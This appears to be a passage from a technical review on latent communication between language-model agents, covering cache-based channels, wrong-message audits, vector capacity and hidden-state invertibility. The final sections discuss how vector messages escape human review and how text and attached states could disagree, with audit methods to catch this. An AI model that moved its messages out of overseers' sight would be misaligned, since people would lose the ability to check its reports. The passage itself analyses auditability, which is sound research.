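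A language model computes its cache from its input, so the cache almost automatically signals, meaning that it carries information about that input. If a classifier can predict the sender's answer from the cache, that shows signalling, but it doesn't show that the receiver listens, meaning that it uses the information. The games also suggest why a receiver might not listen. An agent could already predict the other agent's action well from the payoff table, so the symbol added little. A message may likewise add little if the receiver can read the question itself.

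### An audit with four messages

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, turn this distinction into an audit of latent communication. They apply it to LatentMAS, whose agents are copies of one model that pass on their caches. The procedure is as follows:

1. Keep the receiver's weights, prompt, question and decoding settings fixed. Only the message may change.
2. Run the receiver with no message.
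3. Run it with the real message, which the sender made from the same question.
4. Run it with a message that the sender made from another question in the same test. The message should have about the same length. Repeat this with four such messages and average the results.
5. Run it with a message that the receiver makes for itself from the question, through the same interface and with the same amount of computation.
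6. Compare the results question by question, and calculate confidence intervals for the differences.

These runs supply most of the audit's five measures.

| Measure | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Positive signalling | The message and a fact about the sender | Whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's token probabilities with the real message and with none | Whether the presence of a message affects the receiver |
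| Causal influence of communication | Its token probabilities with the real message and with another question's | Whether the receiver responds to which question the message is about |
| Content-attributable gain | Its accuracy with the same two messages | Whether the right content improves the answers |
| Self-substitution gap | Its accuracy with the real message and with its own | Whether a separate agent improves the answers |

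A message can greatly change the receiver's probabilities without improving its answers. Zhang and Emu found large shifts in the first token's probabilities on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge without a matching gain in accuracy, so the last two measures matter most here.

Let N, O and R be the receiver's accuracy with no message, another question's message and the real one. The overall effect then splits exactly into two parts:

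R − N = (O − N) + (R − O).

The first part is the effect of a message about the wrong question, and the second is the content-attributable gain. The table gives both in percentage points.

| Test and model | Questions × runs | Overall effect | Wrong-question message | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
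| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

The first row shows why the overall effect can mislead. Qwen3-4B scored almost the same on GSM8K with and without messages, although it did not ignore them. A message about another question lowered its score by 6.17 points, and the right content raised it by 5.17 from there. The 95% intervals for both changes exclude zero.

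On MATH-500, the same model gained 15 points, or nine more correct answers out of 60, in a single run. It also got more than half of that gain when the message was about a different problem. The effect of the message's content was the remaining 6.67 points, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 12.50, so it could be very small.

The other results are weaker. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the overall effect of 1.67 points is two more correct answers in 120 attempts. Taken literally, the split means a message about the wrong question helped more than one about the right question, but the sample is too small to establish the direction of either part. The interval for Qwen3-8B's content effect on MATH-500 includes zero, as do the intervals on ARC-Challenge. These results don't show that the content effect is negligible either. Zhang and Emu set the margin for that at one point, and none of the intervals they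 plot for GSM8K and MATH-500 lies within it.

#### Is the second agent needed?

On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the receiver scored 2.00 points lower with the real message than with one it made for itself, though the interval includes zero. The content helped, but there is no evidence that it had to come from another agent. On MATH-500, the receiver scored higher with the real message than with its own. The difference was 6.67 points with Qwen3-4B, where the interval again includes zero, and 10.00 points with Qwen3-8B, where the interval is 2.50 to 20.00.

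Zhang and Emu conclude from the last result that a separate agent can add value even when the content effect is small. However, in the same test, a message about a different problem also did about 8 points better than the self-made one, so most of the advantage did not come from information about the problem. It may instead have come from the self-made message being poor, since that message gave exactly the same accuracy as no message. The agents are also copies of one model, so the second agent has no training knowledge that the receiver lacks.

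### When the receiver needs the message

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a larger audit of LatentMAS, with 500 questions and five runs per test, and found smaller content effects. On GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, the receiver scored 1.52 points higher with the right cache than with another question's cache (90% interval 1.08 to 1.96). With Qwen3-8B, the difference was 0.00 (90% interval −0.98 to 0.98). The two audits used different questions and settings, but the larger one makes a five-point effect look unusually large.

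In these tests the receiver could read the question, so Cheng and colleagues also built a test in which it needed information from the sender. For each example, they invented four new facts of the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel" and gave them to the sender. The receiver saw only one signal word and had to choose which of four names it belonged to. With the sender's cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read irrelevant facts instead, it scored 23% to 25%. With a cache from another example, about 64% of its answers matched that example's facts, so it was using the cache's contents.

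LatentMAS also passes on the cache entries for the sender's prompt, which contains the facts, so the result doesn't show that the sender's reasoning reached the receiver. When the sender passed on only its newest reasoning steps, accuracy fell to about 3.5%, though many answers were also no longer in the right format. Putting the facts into the receiver's prompt as text also worked perfectly.

The same test gave very different results for two other channels:

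| Channel | Right cache | Another example's cache |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, Qwen3-8B copies | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm, Qwen3-8B copies, 11 of 36 layers | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache, Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B | 23% | 23% |

KVComm conveyed some of the facts. The audit detected no transfer of these facts through Cache-to-Cache, the only channel here between different models. This agrees with Cache-to-Cache's near-zero scores when only the sender saw the question, though Cheng and colleagues tested only one published adapter.

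#### A gain without content

On MedQA, Qwen3-8B scored 64.20% without a cache, 74.80% with another question's cache and 75.20% with the right one. Another question's cache therefore gave 10.60 points of the 11.00-point gain, and the right one added 0.40.

Answer format probably explains much of the gain. Without a cache, 554 of 2,500 answers contained no readable choice and were counted as wrong, compared with 34 with the right cache. Among readable answers, the receiver was correct 82% of the time without the cache and 76% with it. The questions that got unreadable answers may have been harder, and leaving them out would inflate the 82%, but better formatting could still account for the whole gain.

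A cache of zeros is a poor substitute for no message. With one, the receiver scored 60.52%, nearly 4 points below what it scored alone, because the empty positions still take part in attention. Random numbers with the same average and spread as a real cache reduced accuracy to zero, so almost any real message would look useful by comparison. Lowe and colleagues likewise warn that blanking a channel after training can make a network fail even if the messages carried no information.

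### Hidden messages that change the answer

A trained channel can pass the wrong-message test clearly. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues tested models that write by starting with masked text and revising it over several passes. Two copies of a model exchanged messages of four 128-number vectors while forming their answers. The researchers kept the models frozen and trained a small adapter for each task.

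In the first task, each agent held part of a chain of lookup facts. In the second, one agent knew which of ten codes to find and the other had the table of codes. In the third, each agent had one of the two facts needed to answer an eight-option science question from the QASC dataset. The table shows the accuracy of one fixed receiver.

| Task and model | Examples | No message | Right message | Another example's message |
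|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of facts, Tiny-A2D | 2,000 | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Code lookup, Dream-7B | 1,024 | 9.8% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| QASC, Dream-7B | 1,000 | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

When the researchers changed the sender's fact, the receiver switched to the answer the new fact implied in 72.9% of the chain examples and in all of the code examples. This is very good evidence that the receiver uses the message, because nothing else in its input had changed.

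On QASC, the right message beat the wrong one by 34.0 points, with a 95% interval of 30.7 to 37.2, but most of that difference is harm from the wrong message. By the split above, the overall effect is −25.8 + 34.0 = 8.2 points, with an interval of 5.7 to 10.7. The researchers took each wrong message from a question with a different answer letter and trained the part that writes the messages to preserve the answer letter. The message may therefore be little more than the sender's guess at the letter, the same shortcut found in some trained stitches.

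Timing also affected the results. On QASC, a single message just before the final answer gave 87.8%, better than four rounds of exchange. In the code task, one late message gave only 10.8%, because the agent with the table had to be told which code to find before it could reply.

The channel depends on its task-specific adapter. Gazzaev and colleagues found no detectable benefit when they reused an adapter on a different kind of task without retraining it. They also didn't compare the channel with text, although a short written message could contain a code or an answer.

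### A text baseline with the same advantages

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the choice of text baseline matters. Its system, Interlat, sends the hidden states of a written plan. The receiver, Qwen2.5-7B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation.

| What the receiver gets | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
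| Hidden states for this task | 70.5% |
| Hidden states for another task | 61.4% |
| No message | 62.1% |
| The written plan, with the receiver trained on hidden states | 64.3% |
| The written plan, with a receiver trained on written plans | 67.1% |

Hidden states beat text by 6.2 points when the receiver had learned to read only hidden states, but by 3.3 points when the text receiver had been trained on text. On MATH, the text-trained receiver scored higher, at 38.4% against 36.9%. The training also rewarded the receiver for responding differently to right and wrong messages, so that reward partly explains the gap between the first two rows.

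Du and colleagues also trained a LLaMA receiver on Qwen's hidden states. It completed 71.0% of the tasks, compared with 69.4% for a LLaMA receiver trained on written plans. This is a promising result for models from different companies, but the researchers report no wrong-task control for this pair.

*J-Comm* (2026) includes a control in a test across model families on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The message had two parts, the sender's hidden states and a second signal. The receiver averaged 75 correct answers with both parts, 71 with the hidden states alone, 69 with the second signal shuffled, and 73 with text. The drop after shuffling suggests that the second signal carried something useful, but this control doesn't test the hidden states, which weren't shuffled.

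### Controls for a convincing claim

- Run the receiver with the channel completely absent. For a trained system, also train a receiver on the same data without a channel.
- Replace the whole message with one that the same sender made from another question. Check how often the two questions share an answer. In the larger audit, this happened for 1.4% of GSM8K pairs but 26% of ARC-Challenge pairs, where there are only four options.
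- Let the receiver make its own message with the same computation. If the channel has an adapter, try a copy of the receiver as the sender.
- Give the sender facts that the receiver can't know or guess, then change one and see whether the answer changes to match.
- Report unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.
- Test an adapter on tasks that played no part in its training.
- Use enough questions and runs to detect the claimed gain. To claim that there is no effect, choose a margin in advance and show that the whole interval lies inside it. Cheng and colleagues used 2.8 points, the average advantage over text that LatentMAS claims.
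- Give the text baseline the same information and training as the latent system, as *HyLaT* (2026) does with a text-only version trained on the same data. Let the sender finish its message, too. One comparison in the LatentMAS paper cut the text to its last 128 tokens and scored 85.5% on GSM8K, while the same paper's agents with full text scored 92.3%.

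## What text loses and what it keeps

The main argument for latent communication is that internal states can carry more information than text. Each token in a written message can hold only a few bits, while the states behind it consist of thousands of numbers. But most of those numbers are determined by text that the receiver could also read.

### Counting the bits

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. Each token in Qwen3-4B comes from a list of 151,669, so it holds at most log₂(151,669), or about 17.2 bits. The hidden state for a token has 2,560 numbers, which take up 40,960 bits at the usual 16 bits each. According to Khare, the KV cache stores 128 numbers for keys and 128 for values for each of eight groups of heads in each of 36 layers. That makes 8 × 128 × 36 × 2 = 73,728 numbers, or 1,179,648 bits per token. This is 144 KiB, the same figure Rossi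 and colleagues give for Qwen3-8B, whose cache has the same shape.

| One position in Qwen3-4B | Numbers | Bits | Compared with a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 17.2 | 1 |
| Hidden state of one layer | 2,560 | 40,960 | 2,380 times |
| KV cache, all layers | 73,728 | 1,179,648 | 68,500 times |

Liu makes a similar comparison and argues that choosing a token discards the other candidate tokens, their probabilities and the weight the model gave to different parts of the context. He also points out that a message of many tokens can hold more than 17 bits.

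Zou and colleagues estimate that latent reasoning in Qwen3-4B can be 235.7 times as efficient as text. Their theorem depends on an assumption about how hidden states represent meaning. The number matches a state in which each of the 2,560 coordinates can take three distinguishable values. Such a state holds about 4,060 bits, which is a tenth of its raw capacity and equals 235.7 tokens' worth. The theorem concerns how much text it would take to express every such state without loss, which a receiver rarely needs. For example, "The second contract replaces the first, except for clause 4" takes about a dozen tokens, or at most about 200 bits.

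When a model reads a text, it computes the cache from the text and its own weights, so a receiver with the same weights can't learn more from the cache than from the text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains at most 17,200 bits, while its cache takes up 1.18 billion. The cache holds the same information in a form that attention can use immediately.

### How much text fits in one vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can read out of a vector, as distinct from the vector's raw size. For each text, they placed one extra vector in front of it and adjusted that vector, with the model's weights frozen, until the model could reproduce the text from it. They then looked for the greatest length at which the model still predicted 99% of the tokens correctly.

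| Model | Tokens of ordinary prose | Tokens of random words |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 |

The results with random words show that the models weren't mostly guessing familiar prose. Llama-3.1-8B reached the same maximum on stories published after the models' release as on old books, so it wasn't reciting its training data either. The limit depended on how unpredictable a text was for the model, not on length itself. More vectors held more text, and 16 were enough for 7,168 tokens in Llama-3.2-1B.

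The capacity is large but well below the raw size of the vector. An input vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits. Kuratov and colleagues estimated that the model got about 4,900 bits of information from it, or 7%. A text of 1,568 tokens could also contain about 15 errors. They measured accuracy with the correct earlier tokens supplied at every step, but when the model writes freely, one error might lead to others.

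Kuratov and colleagues found these vectors by a slow search that needed the finished text and the receiver's weights. No sender produced them, so the results don't establish the capacity of a latent message. Trained systems that compress text into vectors in a single pass can store only about ten tokens per vector without loss, according to their paper. Reciting a text is also an easier test than using it to answer a question, and they say that they don't know what the vectors mean or how useful they would be for other tasks.

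### Hidden states determine the prompt

In a standard language model, the hidden state at the last token almost never loses part of the prompt, even though attention mixes many tokens into one vector. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts give different hidden states at that token with probability one.

The proof treats the model's weights as the variables:

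1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights.
2. A transformer combines smooth operations such as sums, products and exponentials. The distance is therefore a real-analytic function, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point.
3. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve crosses an axis only at isolated points.
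4. The researchers construct weights for which the two states differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere.
5. Random starting weights therefore miss the zero set with probability one, and a finite number of ordinary training steps can't move them onto it.

The researchers also compared the states that 100,000 prompts produced in each of six models, about five billion pairs per model, and found no two the same. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a match was 0.000001.

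The theorem is about exact numbers, but real models round. The last state of Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, so it has at most 2^40,960 possible values. There are more possible prompts than that once prompts are longer than about 2,380 tokens, so some long prompts must share a state. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, and the shared states don't threaten the result in practice. But they do show that being different in principle is a weak property, since two states that differ only in the last decimal place count as different whether or not any receiver can tell them apart.

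Recovering the prompt also takes computation. Nikolaou and colleagues recover it one token at a time. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so their program runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and searches for the second in the same way. On GPT-2 Small, the program recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. It needs the hidden states at every position of a layer, and the researchers leave to future work an efficient method that uses only the last state. A later study, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), also attributes the difficulty to computation, since only one prompt fits the states.

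A receiver from another company can't use this method, because every step runs the sender's own model.

### What a reader can rebuild

How much text loses therefore depends on what the sender wrote down and who reads it.

| What the sender passes on in text | A copy of the sender | A different model |
|---|---|---|
| The full transcript | Rebuilds the sender's states, apart from rounding | Forms its own states from the same words |
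| A summary | Forms states for the summary only | Forms its own states for the summary |
| Nothing from its latent reasoning steps | Could perhaps rerun them from the prompt | Can't recover them |

#### The full transcript

A copy that receives every token the sender read and wrote can run them through its own weights and get the same cache and the same probabilities at every position. If the sender assigned "yes" a 60% probability before writing it, the copy will too. Liu's objection that a chosen token discards the alternatives is therefore wrong in this case. Zou and colleagues prove that a receiver gives the same output from a cache as from the corresponding input. They present this as evidence that caches lose nothing, but it equally shows that the same is true of the input.

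The transcript must be complete, including the sender's instructions and any documents it consulted. It should list the tokens themselves, because a tokenizer may split a written word differently from the way the sender produced it. Rounding can also differ slightly, and Rossi and colleagues warn that other requests a server processes at the same time can change a model's output even with all settings fixed.

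What remains is a question of speed. Liu gives a simple condition for when sending states is worthwhile:

time saved > setup time + size / bandwidth + alignment time + insertion time.

If one copy of Qwen3-8B sends another its cache for a text of 32,768 tokens, it has to transfer 4.8 gigabytes. Rossi and colleagues use two connections as examples. Over a link between graphics cards at 450 gigabytes per second, the transfer takes 11 milliseconds, and over Wi-Fi at 300 megabits per second it takes more than two minutes. The token numbers, at four bytes each, would cross the same Wi-Fi link in about 4 milliseconds. The receiver would then probably need a few seconds to read them, since the much larger Qwen3-32B needed 7 seconds in Heo and colleagues' test. Sending the cache is therefore faster than sending the text inside a data centre, but much slower over an ordinary network.

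#### A summary

Most agents don't forward everything they have read, and a summary leaves things out. In the test where three agents read Wikipedia articles for a fourth, Rossi and colleagues measured how much of the evidence needed for the answer reached the receiver. The written reports contained 85% to 91% of it, depending on the model, while the selected states contained 92% to 96%.

The difference is real but has little to do with text, because any short message requires a selection. When the researchers replaced the receiver's question with an unrelated one and kept one position in sixteen, the share of evidence in the selected states fell from 91% to 65%, and accuracy fell from 46% to 23%. A sender without the receiver's question will drop the wrong things in either format. A written message can also quote its sources word for word, which is close to what the selected states do. If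 something is missing, the receiver can request it. Rossi and colleagues suggest this for their own channel, and it works just as well in writing.

#### Reasoning that never became text

In a system like LatentMAS, agents reason by feeding hidden states back into the model. Rossi and colleagues note that a position produced this way has no token number and exists only as a vector. No transcript contains it, so here text loses something the sender computed.

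A copy of the sender may be able to recover even this lost information. Zou and colleagues describe no random choice in the latent steps, so a copy that has the prompt and the number of steps could probably rerun them, though rounding differences might grow because each step builds on the one before. A different model could not rerun them, because the steps depend on the sender's weights.

There is also little evidence so far that these steps contain much that a receiver needs. In the test with invented facts, the receiver failed when it got only the sender's newest reasoning steps, though its answers had also lost their format. Cheng and colleagues found that Llama models couldn't use the LatentMAS channel at all. The models wrote coherently when they received a cache without latent steps, but a single latent step per agent ruined their output because a rescaling shrank the hidden states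 about 83-fold. This is a fault in one untrained method, and models trained to reason in hidden states may produce more useful steps. If they do, the loss from writing in text will matter more.

#### A different reader

A different model reading a transcript forms its own states instead of rebuilding the sender's, which it usually has no reason to do. But it can miss information that the sender's weights added. For example, after "Michael Jordan plays", the sender's states contain the fact that Jordan plays basketball. If the receiver's weights also encode this fact, it will add it too. Otherwise, it will miss the fact unless the sender writes it down, which the sender can do only if it identifies the fact as worth mentioning. This limitation is the strongest remaining argument for sending states between different models.

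But processing text from scratch can also be an advantage, because a stronger receiver may interpret a passage better than the sender did. A converted cache would give it the weaker model's interpretation instead. In Khare's tests, Qwen3-8B did better on all four sets of questions with a one-sentence hint from Qwen3-4B than with the best mixture of the two models' caches. When the stronger model was the sender, the mixture beat the hint on all four.

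### What text keeps

Any model that reads the language can use a written message without an adapter or access to anyone's weights. Systems that pass states need to read and write the internal states of both models, which is why, as Liu observes, they became practical only after capable open models were released. Text also outlasts the model that wrote it. A company can replace every agent in a system and still use its archived messages, but its stored caches might need new adapters.

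People can also check text. Liu considers this its decisive advantage, and mentions debugging, safety reviews and audits of whether a system does what its users intend. A readable message doesn't always explain why an agent acted, as Lowe and colleagues showed with games in which players ignored symbols. Still, a person can compare a written claim with the facts, search a log for it and notice when it changes. To do the same with a list of vectors, they need another tool, which may itself be wrong.

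Vectors aren't more private than text. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states the prompt in disguise, and argue that anyone who stores or transmits them should protect them as they would the user's own words.

#### Messages that pass through many hands

The last advantage is that tokens are discrete. Suppose a message is a single number that should be 0 or 1, and each relay adds an error of 0.2. After three relays, a 0 has become 0.6, which is closer to 1. If each relay rounds the number it receives to the nearest whole number before passing it on, the errors don't accumulate, and the message can pass through any number of relays.

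Choosing a token is this kind of rounding. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that their recovery method similarly finds the exact text even from slightly damaged states, provided the damage at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states. Errors don't build up, because the method starts each search from the exact tokens it has already found.

A chain of copies of one model can avoid the problem by passing states on without converting them. Each agent adds its own states to those it received and leaves the older ones unchanged. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes the message as growing in proportion to the number of agents. But between different models, each handover translates all the earlier states again. In *Latent-in-the-Middle*, Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026) relayed caches back and forth between models in this way, and accuracy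 on school mathematics fell significantly in all 24 chains from the third translation on. No agent wrote anything between translations, so the losses came from repeated conversion. The experiment had no text relay for comparison, but a text that nobody edits would have arrived unchanged.

In practice, agents rewrite the messages they pass on, and rounding to whole tokens doesn't prevent them from leaving out a condition or misstating a result. Rossi and colleagues tested this by splitting documents of 100,000 to 246,000 tokens among four copies of Qwen3-8B. Each copy read its quarter along with the previous agent's message, and a fifth copy then answered a question. It got 39.3% right when the agents wrote to each other. When they passed on selected internal states instead, it got 54.0% with a quarter of the positions, 44.7% with a sixteenth and 32.7% with one in 128. The researchers used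 only 50 questions, and they had switched to easier ones because the text messages often hit their length limit in a first attempt. The result still suggests that repeated rewriting loses information. It also fits the view that selection matters more than format, since the selected states did worse than text when too few were passed on.

*Agent Primitives* (2026) reports a more extreme contrast. Agents that communicated in text followed an instruction placed in the middle of a long context 15.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for agents that shared caches. Cache sharing also held up better when the researchers added irrelevant or corrupted messages. But copies of one model should produce the same output whether they read a text or receive its cache, so a gap this wide probably comes from how the two systems arranged or shortened the material rather than from the use of text.

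### What agents exchange now

Agents still normally communicate in text. Baser and colleagues describe agents that commonly use written messages or shared memory, and increasingly the same chat channels that people use. In one run they mention, eight agents working on a program exchanged 2,482 messages in six hours, about one every nine seconds. At that volume, the work of writing and rereading messages becomes noticeable, which explains much of the interest in alternatives. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA have both worked on converting caches between models, and Baser and colleagues report that a hosted service for this is beginning to appear.

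Few of the experimental systems are purely latent. In LatentMAS, the last agent writes its answer in text. The version of Rossi and colleagues' message that uses token numbers would also be only partly latent, and a person could read most of it with just a list of the tokens. In their experiments, they sent only vectors because the connection was fast enough that message size didn't matter.

Liu recommends mixed channels wherever a message crosses from one organisation to another or needs human review. The sender would put its main claim in a short text and attach its internal states for the detail. For messages that no user needs to see, he would consider sending states alone if the agents work closely together, have compatible representations and need to communicate faster than writing allows.

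The words and the vectors in a mixed message may disagree. Liu proposes tying them together cryptographically. A signature can prove that they came from the same sender at the same time, but not that they mean the same thing. Even an honest sender could write "approve the contract" and attach states that favor rejecting it, because the summary leaves out the sender's doubts. An auditor could apply the wrong-message control from the previous section to the vectors alone. If the receiver's decision changes, that decision depends on more than the text.

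Inspecting the vectors directly is harder. An auditor who has the sender's weights and its states at every position could recover the prompt with the method of Nikolaou and colleagues. That method would not work on the latent reasoning steps, because it searches for the token behind each state, and those states have none. LatentMAS has a debugging mode that generates text alongside the latent steps so that developers can inspect them. This text shows what the sender would have written at that point, which may differ from what the next agent takes from the states.
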